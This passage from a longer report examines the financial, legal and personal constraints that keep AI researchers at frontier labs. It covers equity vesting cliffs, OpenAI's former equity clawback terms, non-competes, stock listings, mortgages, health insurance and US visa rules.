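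Sanders and Schneier mention studies showing that researchers accept salaries roughly 20% lower for industry jobs that let them publish than for comparable jobs that don't. They take this as a sign that universities can compete on something other than pay. But both kinds of job are in industry, so a lab could also hire researchers for less by letting them publish.

The discount is also small compared with the pay gap between labs and universities. For a lab researcher who receives $900,000 a year in salary and shares, a 20% cut would leave $720,000, while moving to a professorship at $170,000 would mean an 81% cut. A few people might accept that just for the freedom to publish, but most would need other reasons too.

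### Should universities try to compete on pay?

Sanders and Schneier argue that very high pay for a few people harms science in two ways. It draws researchers out of universities, which do work that has no obvious commercial use and can criticise companies independently. It also encourages the belief that progress depends on lone geniuses, when large teams produce most of the work that matters. They cite research showing that papers by bigger collaborations tend to have more impact. They also fear that rich universities will copy the companies and spend their money on star researchers.

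The point about teams is weaker than it looks, because even though much of science is teamwork, the person who decides what a large team does can still be worth an enormous salary. If one researcher's idea makes a $1 billion computing project 10% cheaper, it saves $100 million. The companies may be right to pay what they do, given what they want. On the separate question of whether the result is good for everyone else, Sanders and Schneier's argument about independence is much more persuasive.

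They propose that universities raise pay for graduate students and postdocs, limit the growth of star professors' salaries, and count work such as advising governments and maintaining free software toward promotion. They also want public institutions to build AI together, as two Swiss universities and a national computing centre did with Apertus, a language model whose data and design are open to everyone.

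Raising junior pay is probably the best of these ideas, since it helps the people most likely to leave. Giving each of the roughly 12,000 academic AI researchers in Akcigit and colleagues' data an extra $20,000 a year would cost $240 million a year, slightly less than the four-year package Meta reportedly offered to one person. The raise would fall far short of matching frontier lab pay, but it would cover a good part of the average pay gap between universities and ordinary industry jobs in the 2010s. It is unknown how many researchers it would keep in universities.

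Limiting senior pay is riskier because each professor who leaves affects many students, though older academics have rarely left in the past and a university might lose few of them. Miserocchi and colleagues cite research showing that when technology companies hired AI professors away, fewer of the students left behind founded startups. A university that held down a leading professor's salary to pay its postdocs better could also lose the person those postdocs came to work with.

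Companies' money may also help universities. High pay makes AI attractive to students, who mostly train at universities, and companies fund a good deal of academic research. The number of academics in Akcigit and colleagues' AI data rose from 3,800 in the early 2000s to 12,000 in about 2020, while the pay gap was widening. The number in industry grew faster, from 3,500 to 22,500, so universities lost much of their share of the field without shrinking. We can't tell how many of the new academics came because of the pay, and many of them were students or part-time teachers, not professors.

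According to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), industry-funded papers receive more citations than other AI papers, but their share of the total has fallen by 14% since 2020. They also increasingly cite one another. A company is unlikely to fund research that might embarrass it, so even generous corporate grants are a poor substitute for independent research.

More PhD students help universities only if enough of them stay. Miserocchi and colleagues report that 26% of computer scientists who finished their PhDs in 2005 held tenure-track posts three years later, compared with 15% of those who finished in 2020. The share working at the six big firms rose from 5% to 11%. At the 2020 rate, a field has to produce about 1.7 times as many PhDs as it did at the 2005 rate to supply the same number of new professors. AI may well have grown that much, but the same number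 of new professors would then have to teach and supervise far more students.

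## How do shares and contracts make leaving expensive?

High pay can attract a researcher to a lab, but when they can afford to leave depends more on the terms of their shares. For example, a new researcher might receive a grant of $4 million in shares, vesting monthly over 48 months with a 12-month cliff. They would earn about $83,000 in shares each month, but the first twelve instalments would vest together at the end of the first year. If they resigned after ten months, they would keep none of the shares. If they resigned after 14 months, they would keep $1.17 million and lose the remaining $2.83 million.

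| Months worked | Shares kept | Shares lost | Shares lost if the price has tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Nothing | $4.00 million | $12.0 million |
| 12 | $1.00 million | $3.00 million | $9.0 million |
| 14 | $1.17 million | $2.83 million | $8.5 million |
| 24 | $2.00 million | $2.00 million | $6.0 million |
| 36 | $3.00 million | $1.00 million | $3.0 million |

For someone who has decided to leave and is only choosing a date, the money gained by staying longer matters more than the total. Staying from month 10 to month 12 is worth $1 million, while staying from month 12 to month 14 is worth about $167,000. The cliff is therefore a strong reason to finish the first year but no reason to stay longer.

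The $2.83 million is pay for 34 months of work that the researcher will no longer do, not property that the company takes back. In that sense it resembles lost salary, but unlike salary, its value changes with the share price.

### Why a rising share price makes it harder to go

A lab normally fixes the number of shares on the day it makes the grant. If a researcher receives a $4 million grant in 48 monthly instalments and the share price then triples, each remaining instalment is worth $250,000, and leaving at month 14 with 34 instalments left costs $8.5 million. A colleague who joined at month 14 with a new $4 million grant would earn only about $83,000 a month in shares. Two-thirds of the $8.5 million therefore comes from having joined before the price rose, and the researcher receives it only by staying.

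Anthropic's share price slightly more than tripled between the April 2026 tender offer and the November listing. The company's valuation had already risen from less than $20 billion to $965 billion in about two years, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX* (2026).

A rival lab would have to offer $8.5 million in new shares to make up for what the researcher would lose by moving, and a university or nonprofit couldn't offer nearly that much. A rising share price therefore raises the cost of leaving frontier AI far more than the cost of moving to another lab.

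An employee who waits for all their shares to vest before leaving may never reach that point, because many large technology companies grant staff new shares every year. If each yearly grant is worth $1 million and vests evenly over four years, the unvested total never falls below $1.5 million after the first few years.

Vested stock options can also be expensive to keep after leaving. US companies have traditionally cancelled them if a leaver doesn't use them within 90 days, partly because a tax advantage for the employee runs out after three months. For example, someone might leave a private company with options to buy 100,000 shares at $3 each when the shares are worth $30. They would have 90 days to find $300,000, and could also owe roughly $750,000 in federal tax on a gain they can't yet turn into cash. Some companies now give leavers several years instead, so the deadline is worth checking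 before signing a contract.

### Leaving before the first shares vest

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over concerns about AI safety. He had worked there for four months, and staff must stay for six before any shares vest, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. Nobody has published the size of his grant. If it was $4 million, vesting evenly over four years, he would have received $500,000 in shares by staying two more months.

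Coxon told Axios that leaving with no Anthropic shares meant having nothing to gain from a higher valuation. That is a good answer to people who suspect that warnings about powerful AI are a form of advertising. But Coxon still has a financial interest in the industry through shares in OpenAI, a previous employer. Those shares may also have made it easier to leave. The case shows that a vesting cliff two months away doesn't stop everyone from leaving, but someone with no other shares might choose differently.

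The departures from Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati started in February 2025, seem at first to fit the pattern expected from a one-year cliff, with staff leaving soon after they pass it. By May 2026, 13 of the 42 founding staff had left, according to Business Insider's *Mira Murati's AI dream team got their stock options* (2026). Seven went to Meta, five to OpenAI and one to Elon Musk's xAI. People familiar with the matter mentioned both the cliff, which many founding staff had just passed, and the size of rivals' offers, some worth hundreds of millions of dollars over several years. Joshua Gross, an engineer, fits this account, having joined in February 2025 and moved to Meta by the following spring, as NDTV Profit's *Joshua Gross Rejoins Meta From Thinking Machines Lab* reports.

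Investors had valued the company at $12 billion, so a founding employee with a 0.5% stake would have gained shares worth $15 million on paper by staying a full year.

But the cliff can't easily explain all 13 departures. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder, left for Meta in autumn 2025. Two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, rejoined OpenAI in January 2026 with a colleague, Sam Schoenholz, about eleven months after the company began. Unless these four had unusual vesting terms, they left before reaching the cliff. The Wall Street Journal's *The Messy Human Drama That Dealt a Blow* reports that Zoph and two others had told Murati that they disagreed with the company's direction and might leave. Murati fired Zoph two days later, and all three signed with OpenAI within hours. Murati blamed Zoph's performance and conduct, while Zoph says Murati fired him only after learning of the plan to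 leave.

Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*, suggest further reasons for the departures, including a shortage of computing power and frustration about what the company planned to sell. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with the staff told them the departures were mostly about money. They also report that Google and Meta have offered researchers shares that vest faster than usual, sometimes within months. Someone who takes such an offer can afford to leave the new employer sooner.

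Tulloch left Meta too, in September 2026, after less than a year. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reports that Tulloch delayed leaving until the company had launched its Muse models. A product launch can therefore delay a resignation, although more of Tulloch's shares may have vested during the wait.

Several labs have now shortened or abolished their cliffs. Besides OpenAI, xAI loosened its rule in the summer of 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Anthropic's finance chief had a one-year cliff in 2024, so the six-month cliff that Coxon describes may also be a recent change. With no cliff, the researcher in the example would keep $833,000 instead of nothing when leaving after ten months, though removing the cliff makes no difference after the first year.

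In *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, Walker (2025) thinks that startups in general are unlikely to follow OpenAI in dropping the cliff. Business Insider reports that some pay specialists instead want vesting to start only after five years, which would mean that someone who resigned after 59 months would keep none of their equity.

### When OpenAI put vested shares at risk

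Until May 2024, OpenAI's contracts allowed the company to cancel vested shares, which its staff had already earned and were supposed to own.

OpenAI's employees then held "profit participation units", which gave them a claim on the company's future profits. They could sell these units only in tender offers that OpenAI organised. The papers they signed on joining required anyone who left to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose all their units, including vested ones. A general release is normally a promise not to sue, but the document OpenAI gave leavers also contained a lifelong promise not to criticise the company (a non-disparagement agreement) and forbade them to tell anyone that this promise existed. OpenAI could also exclude former staff from its tender offers, which would have left them unable to sell their units.

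Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement. He expected to lose vested equity units worth about $1.7 million, some 85% of his family's wealth. On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper described the agreements in *Vox*. Sam Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and said he was embarrassed that its documents had allowed it to. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing them from the non-disparagement promise, unless it had made the same promise to them. It also said it would not cancel vested units, and Kokotajlo kept his.

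The threat could work even if OpenAI never carried it out, because departing employees had 60 days to decide and couldn't know that the company would back down. Unlike with an ordinary vesting cliff, which costs new employees the most, long-serving staff stood to lose the most, because they had the most vested units. They probably also knew the most about the company.

### What the law protects in 2026

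No US law gives departing employees a general right to criticise a former employer without risking their money, but several laws limit what a contract can do. In California, a separation agreement can't stop someone from talking about harassment, discrimination or other conduct at work that they reasonably believe is illegal. This protection would not have helped Kokotajlo much, since building AI recklessly is not in itself illegal. Federal rules also forbid companies to stop anyone from reporting possible securities law violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator.

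In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces federal labour law, ruled against severance agreements that broadly forbid ordinary staff to criticise their employer. The ruling doesn't protect supervisors, a category that could include a senior researcher who runs a team, and a later board could reverse it.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, comes closest to addressing the problem. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them, or use a contract to silence them, for telling the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. But the law doesn't protect someone who goes to a newspaper, and a capabilities researcher with the same worry may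 not qualify.

These laws don't protect someone who resigns before any shares vest, as Coxon did. California now gives signing bonuses slightly more protection. For contracts signed since the start of 2026, an employer can reclaim a bonus from someone who quits only if the agreement runs for two years or less and the amount owed shrinks with time worked. A researcher who took a $1 million bonus on a two-year agreement and left after 18 months would owe at most $250,000.

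### Non-competes and paid notice

A non-compete clause forbids someone who leaves a company to work for its competitors, usually for a fixed period. California courts won't enforce these clauses against employees, and since 2024 state law has extended the ban to contracts signed outside California. A researcher in San Francisco can therefore leave OpenAI and immediately join Anthropic, but trade secret law and confidentiality agreements still forbid them to take code or publish OpenAI's confidential methods.

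Other American states have different rules on non-competes. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, tried to ban them nationwide in 2024, but a federal court in Texas struck the rule down, and the commission dropped its appeal in 2025.

In the UK, courts will enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate business interest and is no broader than necessary. Employers often combine it with garden leave, a long notice period during which they keep paying employees but keep them away from work. TechCrunch reported in April 2025 that London-based Google DeepMind was using non-competes of up to a year for some UK staff and paying them for that time. In November 2025 the British government asked for views on reforming these clauses, with options ranging from a limit on their length to an outright ban.

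A year away from the work is a serious setback for someone who wants to join a rival, since much of what they know will be out of date by the end of it. It is less of a problem for someone who wants to go independent. A university or a charity doesn't usually compete with an AI company, so a non-compete clause may not apply, although much depends on its exact wording. People on garden leave also receive a salary, but they are still employees, which normally means that they can't start another job or publish freely. Their contract determines whether their shares continue to vest.

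The best evidence on how much non-competes keep people from changing jobs comes from Michigan, which began enforcing them in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed an old law. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming found in 2009 that inventors in Michigan then became about 8% less likely to change employers, relative to inventors in other states that didn't enforce non-competes. The effect was larger for specialists, which most frontier AI researchers are. Forfeiting $8.5 million might deter people much more. The study measured moves between companies, not departures for independent work.

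### Do unvested shares keep people?

Companies act as if unvested shares keep employees from leaving, but employees with large grants may stay because they like the job. To tell whether the shares keep them, researchers need a case in which unvested shares suddenly vest for a reason unrelated to how employees feel about the job.

In 2005, a new US accounting rule was about to make companies record the cost of any stock options that had not yet vested, which would have reduced their reported profits. More than 700 companies avoided this by letting the options vest early, so their executives could leave without losing them. *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* (Jochem, Ladika and Sautner, 2018) found that the rate at which chief executives left voluntarily then rose from 6% to 19%.

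This is strong evidence that unvested options had been keeping some people in their jobs, since the companies changed the terms to improve their accounts, not because anyone was about to resign. But the effect was limited, as about four in five chief executives stayed even when they could have taken their options with them. Many of those who left were presumably already rich and near the end of their careers, unlike a 28-year-old researcher in their second year at a lab.

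Shares seem to delay ordinary employees' departures more than they prevent them. In *The Option to Quit* (2018), Serdar Aldatmaz, Paige Ouimet and Edward Van Wesep studied American companies that gave large option grants to employees at all levels. Fewer people left in the first years after a grant, but in the third year departures rose by about as much as they had fallen in total.

If this is true of AI labs, someone who plans to go independent will often do so eventually. A three-year delay still matters in a field that moves this fast, both to the researcher, whose reason for leaving may be urgent, and to whoever hoped to hire them. Neither study separates people who joined a competitor from people who left their industry, so they can't show whether shares do more to discourage the second group from leaving. The tripled share price example suggests that they would, because nobody compensates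 that group for what it forfeits.

### Does a listing free people to go?

A stock market listing should make it easier to leave, because it lets employees sell vested shares and live on the money. But it can also raise the value of their unvested shares, which should make leaving harder.

Studies of earlier stock market listings mostly find that people leave afterward. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), Shai Bernstein compared technology companies that went public with others that filed to do so but withdrew. Because the two groups might have differed in quality, Bernstein used changes in the Nasdaq index in the two months after each filing, since a falling market makes a company more likely to withdraw but has little to do with the quality of its research. The companies that went public lost more of their skilled inventors, and the inventors who stayed produced less influential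 patents.

Money may not be the only reason people leave after a listing. Managers of a public company have to satisfy outside shareholders, which can make its research more cautious and less interesting. But another study, *Going Entrepreneurial?* (2017) by Tania Babina, Paige Ouimet and Rebecca Zarutskie, points to money. It used US Census data to track where people went afterward, and found that more of them left for startups but moves to established companies did not increase. If people had come to dislike their jobs, both kinds of move should have increased. The more likely explanation is that people with money in the bank can afford to take a risk. A job at a small research nonprofit is a similar kind of risk, though neither study counted moves to such nonprofits.

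Anthropic's listing in November 2026 could become the largest test so far. A standard lock-up, such as the template in Cooley's *Shares Eligible for Future Sale*, prevents insiders from selling any shares for 180 days. Anthropic's staff could sell some much sooner. An employee with $6 million in vested shares at the listing price could sell $600,000 worth on the first day and can sell another $2.1 million worth after the annual results in early 2027. Most staff will have to sell the rest ($3.3 million worth in this example) through trading plans. They can set these up only in a five-day period around each set of quarterly results, and many must then wait 60 days before the first sale, twice the legal minimum, according to Mint. The seven co-founders can't sell most of their shares for a year, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*.

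The lock-up delays the cash but doesn't itself give anyone a reason to stay, since former employees could also sell in the first sales, according to Financial Express. The terms are also far looser than those of Anthropic's 2025 share buyback. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reports that the buyback was open only to people with at least two years' service, who could sell at most a fifth of their shares, up to a limit of $2 million.

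How much the listing frees employees to leave depends mainly on when they joined. A researcher hired at the start of 2023 on a four-year schedule had vested almost all of their first grant by November 2026. One hired at the start of 2026 had vested about a fifth, and the unvested four-fifths had just become much more valuable. Most Anthropic employees are closer to the second case. Some AI researchers change jobs specifically to get shares before a listing, according to Axios, and they have only just begun to vest.

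A wave of early employees could therefore leave while most of their colleagues stay. It is too soon to tell, and many who plan to leave may wait for the second sale in early 2027, when they can sell more than three times as much of their stock as on the first day.

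## Do mortgages, debts and visas keep researchers in their jobs?

A researcher with enough vested shares to leave a lab may still feel unable to, because their household has taken on costs that only a lab income can cover. Mortgage payments, nursery fees and money sent to parents are hard to cut quickly. These costs shorten the household's *runway*, which is how long it can cover its expenses from savings and a reduced income.

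A researcher's runway, the number of months their savings will last, is their savings divided by the gap between monthly costs and monthly income. For example, a researcher with $600,000 in savings might leave for a fellowship that pays $5,000 a month. If the household's fixed costs are $15,000 a month, the savings shrink by $10,000 a month and last 60 months. If the costs are $25,000, the savings shrink by $20,000 a month and last 30 months. These figures ignore tax, inflation and any return on the savings.

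| Fixed costs per month | Runway with the fellowship | Runway without it |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 120 months | 60 months |
| $15,000 | 60 months | 40 months |
| $25,000 | 30 months | 24 months |

If the household's costs rise from $15,000 to $25,000 a month, its savings last 30 months instead of 60. The fellowship of $5,000 a month also becomes much less useful, adding only six months at the higher level of costs compared with 20 at the lower one. To cover the higher costs for 60 months, the household would need $1.2 million in savings or a fellowship of $15,000 a month. If the researcher's partner brings home $8,000 a month, the savings last 25 years instead of five at the lower level of costs, but only 50 months instead of 30 at the higher one.

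A household in San Francisco can easily spend $25,000 a month. A $2 million mortgage at 6.5% costs about $12,600 a month over 30 years, and property tax on a $2.5 million house adds roughly $2,500. A lab salary of $400,000 comes to about $20,000 a month after tax, so the household is already selling shares to cover the other $5,000. If the researcher leaves, the household loses both the salary and the future shares it had planned to sell.

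Nobody seems to have measured how mortgages, debts or household spending affect whether AI researchers stay or leave. The studies below are about students, inventors and ordinary homeowners, most of whom earned far less than lab researchers do.

### Student debt and first jobs

The clearest evidence that debt steers people away from modestly paid work comes from *Constrained After College* (Rothstein and Rouse, 2007). The paper studies a wealthy, highly selective American university that replaced student loans with grants, first for poorer students who started in 1998 and then, from 2001, for everyone on financial aid. Students from similar families therefore graduated with very different debts, depending on when they enrolled. Among those who needed aid, the average loan total fell from $15,485 in the classes of 1999 to 2001 to less than $3,500 in the classes of 2005 and 2006. Students without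 aid served as a comparison group to account for changes in the job market.

An extra $10,000 of debt made graduates 5 to 6 percentage points less likely to take a job in a nonprofit, government or education, from a baseline of about 17%. Most of the drop was in education jobs. The extra debt also raised starting salaries by about $2,000 a year, though this estimate is less certain.

These effects are surprisingly large. A $10,000 loan cost about $1,380 a year to repay over ten years, and a typical graduate's debt was just over 1% of their lifetime earnings, so it should hardly have affected the choices of someone planning for a whole career. Rothstein and Rouse consider two explanations: that graduates dislike owing money, or that they can't borrow enough to get through their first, badly paid years. They lean towards the second, partly because debt reduced graduates' actual donations to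 the university more than the donations they had pledged as students, which suggests they hadn't foreseen how short of money they would be.

The size of the effect can't carry over to lab staff, because $10,000 is about two weeks' take-home pay on a $400,000 salary. The effect also can't keep growing in proportion to the debt. At 5 percentage points per $10,000, a debt of $34,000 would leave no one in public-interest jobs. But the study may be a good guide to people choosing their first job. A new graduate with $40,000 in loans and offers from a lab and a small nonprofit could clear the debt within a few months at the lab, but might spend years repaying it at the nonprofit.

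*The Price of Borrowing for College* (Guo and Zhong, 2026) suggests that a lack of savings can have the same effect as debt. It uses US surveys of graduates from 2003 to 2019 to compare students who started college when federal loan rates were high with those who started when they were low. Guo and Zhong expected the rates to matter more in regions with many private universities, where students rely more on loans. Students facing higher rates borrowed less and used more of their own and their families' money, so they had less to fall back on after graduating. In a region with a typical share of private universities, a rate one percentage point higher raised later earnings by about 2.2%. It also made graduates less likely to be self-employed or to work for small firms, and less satisfied with the independence their jobs gave them. The finding about independence is more relevant here than the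 rise in pay, because independence is a large part of what a researcher gains by leaving a lab.

### Mortgages and starting out alone

Becoming an independent researcher is a little like starting a business, since both mean giving up a steady salary for an uncertain income. *Mortgage Debt and Entrepreneurship* (Bracke, Hilber and Silva, 2017) followed about 5,200 heads of households aged 20 to 55 in England between 1991 and 2008. It counted people as entrepreneurs only if they were self-employed and had staff, which excluded most people who became self-employed because they couldn't find a job.

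Bracke and colleagues found that a fairly large increase in mortgage debt (one standard deviation, or about £32,000) cut the chance of being an entrepreneur by 10% to 20%. The sample's average rate was 4.7%, so this is a fall of roughly half a percentage point to one percentage point. A simple comparison between people showed no link, but people who are drawn to risk may both borrow more and start more businesses, which would hide any deterrent effect. The researchers therefore compared the same people at times when they owed more or less relative to the value of their home. They also used changes in house prices to predict how much people would have had to borrow.

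They argue that a household with large payments to make has less left over if its income falls, so it becomes more cautious. If so, mortgages should deter people most from the riskiest businesses, and the effect did appear only in industries where profits vary a lot. By the same logic, a mortgage should discourage a researcher more from living on one-year grants than from taking a permanent university post, even if both pay the same.

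The result probably applies better to a Google DeepMind researcher in London than to someone in San Francisco. If selling the house doesn't cover the debt, a British lender can pursue the borrower for up to six years. A California lender usually can't do this on a loan used to buy the borrower's home, so default is less frightening there. Lab staff also have more savings than the English households studied, whose members earned about £21,000 a year on average. A researcher with $3 million in savings can keep up mortgage payments through several years of low income.

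### Giving up a cheap mortgage

Most American mortgages have an interest rate fixed for up to 30 years, and a borrower who moves must normally repay the loan and take out a new one at the current rate. Households that borrowed at 3% in 2021 therefore have a strong reason to stay in their homes.

*Mortgage Lock-In, Mobility, and Labor Reallocation* (Fonseca and Liu, 2024) used credit records to compare people whose mortgage rates differed because they had happened to borrow at different times. A one-percentage-point rise in current rates relative to a household's locked-in rate made the household 9% less likely to move, and 16% less likely between 2022 and 2024. Fewer people also switched into or out of self-employment. In a 2023 draft based on millions of borrowers, Fonseca and Liu estimated that the average household would have needed about $52,000 to make up for losing its old rate. Homeowners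 who would have lost the most by giving up their old rate hardly responded when wages rose in counties 50 to 150 miles away.

Economists disagree about how much mortgage lock-in matters for jobs. Aladangady, Krimmel and Scharlemann (2024), in *Locked In*, argue that the usual method exaggerates the effect, because people who already plan to move don't bother to refinance, so having a high mortgage rate looks like a cause of moving. After correcting for this, they still attribute 44% of the fall in borrowers' moves between 2021 and 2022 to lock-in, but nearly all of it was in moves within the same area, and moves between metropolitan areas hardly changed. But Altindag, Nunley and Seals (2026) find that lock-in reduced the number of college-educated homeowners moving to places where their payments would have been much higher, while renters were unaffected. The two results may be compatible,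 since graduates are more likely than other borrowers to move a long way for a job.

Low-rate mortgages probably have only a small effect on whether researchers leave AI labs. Someone who leaves OpenAI to work independently can stay in the same house. Anyone who bought after rates rose in 2022 has no low rate to lose by moving. Most Anthropic staff joined in 2025 or 2026, and many of them were presumably too young to have bought a house in 2021.

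Lock-in becomes an obstacle when a researcher has to cut costs to leave. A household that borrowed $1.5 million over 30 years at 3% pays about $6,300 a month. At 6.5%, the same payment would cover a new 30-year loan of only $1 million, so the household would have to borrow more than a third less to lower its payment. Selling the family home to pay for a few years of research may therefore achieve very little.

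Heavy debt can also keep people in one area without keeping them at one employer. *House Prices, Mortgage Debt, and Labor Mobility* (Gopalan, Hamilton and colleagues, 2017) found that Americans who owed more than their homes were worth were 3.5 percentage points less likely to move in a given year. But people with larger mortgages relative to the value of their homes changed jobs more often within their own postal area. Several frontier labs have offices in San Francisco, so a researcher with a big mortgage can switch between them without moving house. A mortgage therefore probably does more to keep researchers in frontier AI than at any one company.

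### What money worries do to research

Financial strain may affect the quality of independent research as well as the decision to attempt it. *Do Household Wealth Shocks Affect Productivity?* (Bernstein, McQuade and Townsend, 2021) compared inventors who worked for the same firm and lived in the same metropolitan area, but whose homes lost different amounts of value in the 2008 financial crisis. Those who lost more became less productive, and their inventions were worth less to their employers. The decline was larger among inventors at greater risk of financial distress, and moves to less innovative firms or jobs did not explain it.

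The inventors had the same employers and the same local economy, so their own losses are the most likely cause. The study doesn't measure whether anyone resigned, and a lab employee with millions in vested shares is unlikely to be in financial distress. The study is more relevant to someone already living on a fellowship. If watching their savings run down makes researchers less inventive, they may produce much less in the last year of a 30-month runway than in the first. They may also start looking for a job well before the money runs out, or choose safe projects that will impress an employer.

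### When wealth makes it easier to leave

Property and shares can also pay for a departure. *Financing Constraints, Home Equity, and Selection into Entrepreneurship* studied a Danish mortgage reform that let homeowners borrow against their homes for purposes other than housing. More of them then started businesses. The people whom the reform encouraged had been earning more than other founders, and many of their firms lasted. This need not contradict the English study, because the Danish loans gave people cash to start a business with, whereas money borrowed to buy a house is already spent.

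Selling vested shares is better still, because it raises cash without creating a debt. A researcher who sells enough to have $3 million after tax could cover costs of $15,000 a month for more than 16 years with no other income, or $25,000 a month for ten. Departures after earlier stock market listings are consistent with people leaving once they have this kind of money, and Anthropic's listing has given many of its longer-serving staff enough to leave.

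Many people in this position still don't leave. Richard Ngo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI until 2024, argued in June 2026 that people often already have the money they say they need before they can leave, or find that the amount keeps rising.

The savings a researcher needs before leaving can rise without any self-deception. Someone who wants five years of security, spends $15,000 a month and expects a fellowship paying $5,000 a month needs $600,000. If they buy a bigger house while saving and their costs reach $25,000 a month, they need $1.2 million for the same five years. A pay rise that goes into fixed costs can therefore make leaving harder.

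Ngo's other point, that people often have enough money already, is plausible for early employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. If someone with $10 million in vested shares and modest expenses says they can't afford to leave, money is unlikely to be the real reason. They may fear losing status or colleagues, or may like the work. Ngo's point is less convincing for someone who joined last year, has a small child and supports two parents abroad. It is an observation rather than a survey finding, so it doesn't show how many people are in each position.

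Researchers can test a personal savings threshold by writing down their monthly costs, the number of months to cover and the resulting sum well before they reach it. If their savings pass that sum and they pick a new one, Ngo is probably right about them. The test doesn't work if the household's needs have really changed, for example because of an illness.

### Family health insurance

In the US, most people of working age get health insurance through an employer. The average annual premium for a family was $26,993 in 2025, according to KFF, a health research organisation, and workers paid about a quarter of it. A federal law, COBRA, generally lets people keep the company's insurance for up to 18 months after leaving, but they may have to pay the whole premium plus 2%, or about $2,300 a month for the average family plan.

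This expense is minor on a lab income but would take 46% of a $60,000 fellowship. If the lab had been paying the whole premium, the extra cost would cut the 60-month runway to about 49 months, assuming a replacement policy cost the same after COBRA ran out.

Older research shows that health insurance from an employer can keep people in their jobs. In 1994 the economist Brigitte Madrian estimated that it cut voluntary job changes among married American men by about 25%, from 16% to 12% a year. Insurers could then refuse to cover someone with an existing illness. Federal law has forbidden this since 2014, so the effect is probably smaller today, and it should be smallest for people who can easily pay the premium themselves. The effect doesn't arise in the same way in Britain, where the National Health Service covers residents whether or not they have a job.

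A fellowship that includes family insurance may be worth more than one with a slightly larger stipend, particularly to a researcher whose partner doesn't have insurance through work.

### Visas

Savings aren't enough to let researchers resign if their right to live in the US depends on their job. In 2022, about 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the US, according to the think tank MacroPolo. Many of those from abroad have since become citizens or permanent residents and can resign without losing their right to stay. The others often hold an H-1B visa, for skilled workers, or an O-1, for people with extraordinary ability. Both require a sponsor in the US.

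When a sponsored job ends, the worker may normally stay for up to 60 days, or until their permitted stay runs out if that is sooner. According to the National Law Review, this grace period also covers people who resign. The government doesn't have to grant it. Even a researcher with five years of savings has at most 60 days to arrange another legal basis for staying.

Workers on temporary visas whose jobs end often have options besides leaving the US within 60 days, according to *Options for Nonimmigrant Workers Following Termination of Employment*, guidance that the US immigration agency, USCIS, has since archived as out of date. The National Law Review reports that they can stay longer if, within those 60 days, a new employer petitions for them or they apply for permanent residence, a different visa status or a work permit based on "compelling circumstances". But some of these options don't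 allow people to work, Temple University warns. Visitors may not work at all and students may do so only within limits, according to USCIS guidance quoted in The American Bazaar's *Regulations permit a discretionary 60-day grace period in several categories including H-1B*.

The Department of Homeland Security plans to abolish the 60-day grace period, and the White House finished reviewing the proposal on 27 August 2026, clearing the way for publication, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DHS Moves Closer to Eliminating the 60-Day Grace Period for H-1B Workers*. The grace period still applied that month, according to Drexel University's *Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to Propose Eliminating the 60-day Grace Period*. Without it, a researcher would need to arrange their next step before their last day at the lab.

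A fellowship preserves a researcher's H-1B status only if it includes a sponsored job. A stipend that a foundation pays to an individual doesn't qualify. If a university or nonprofit hires the researcher and files a petition, the researcher can usually start work as soon as the government receives it, and normally won't have to enter the annual H-1B lottery again. But the employer must pay at least the going rate for that job in that area, and $60,000 a year could well be too little for an AI researcher in San Francisco.

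Self-employment is possible but awkward. Since January 2025, the rules have explicitly allowed people to hold an H-1B through a company they control, but the first two approvals are limited to 18 months each. The company must still offer a genuine skilled job and pay the going rate. The O-1 is more flexible, because an agent can sometimes sponsor someone who works for several clients, but the researcher has to show in advance what work they will do. Neither visa suits someone who wants to spend a year reading and deciding what to study.

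Evidence on other skilled workers suggests that visas restrict some moves much more than others. Jennifer Hunt and Bin Xie (2019) found that people on temporary work visas changed jobs voluntarily about as often as similar Americans. But they moved much more often when they received permanent residence, which suggests that waiting for it had reduced job changes by about 20%. Michael Roach and John Skrentny (2019) found that foreign graduates of US science and engineering PhD programmes were at least as interested as Americans in working for startups, but only about half as likely to end up at one. Large companies have lawyers who routinely file visa petitions, while a new research nonprofit with six staff may never have filed one.

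Permanent residence removes the visa constraint, and accomplished researchers can often apply for it without an employer. People born in India or China may then wait years to receive it, and a researcher who relies on a lab's application may have to restart parts of the process if they leave too early. For someone near the end of that wait, staying another year can be sensible even if they have plenty of money and want to leave. A nonprofit that hires researchers as employees and sponsors their visas could recruit people who would have to turn down a larger stipend that came without sponsorship.

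## What besides money keeps researchers in the labs?

Some researchers stay even though they have permanent residence, modest costs and enough vested shares to live on for years. If Ngo is right, many of them already have the money they say they are waiting for. On 5 October 2026 New York magazine published interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and they described giving up much besides money. The interviews, which Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026) summarises in Chinese, compare leaving a lab to giving up citizenship. Daniel Kokotajlo recalled a researcher telling him that he was nobody now and asking who would protect him.

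Resigning from a lab is like giving up a passport in that a person loses many unrelated things at once. A researcher who leaves loses access to powerful computers, unreleased models and inside information, as well as colleagues and status, even if they care about only one or two of these. An outside employer can replace only some of them.

### Computers, models and information

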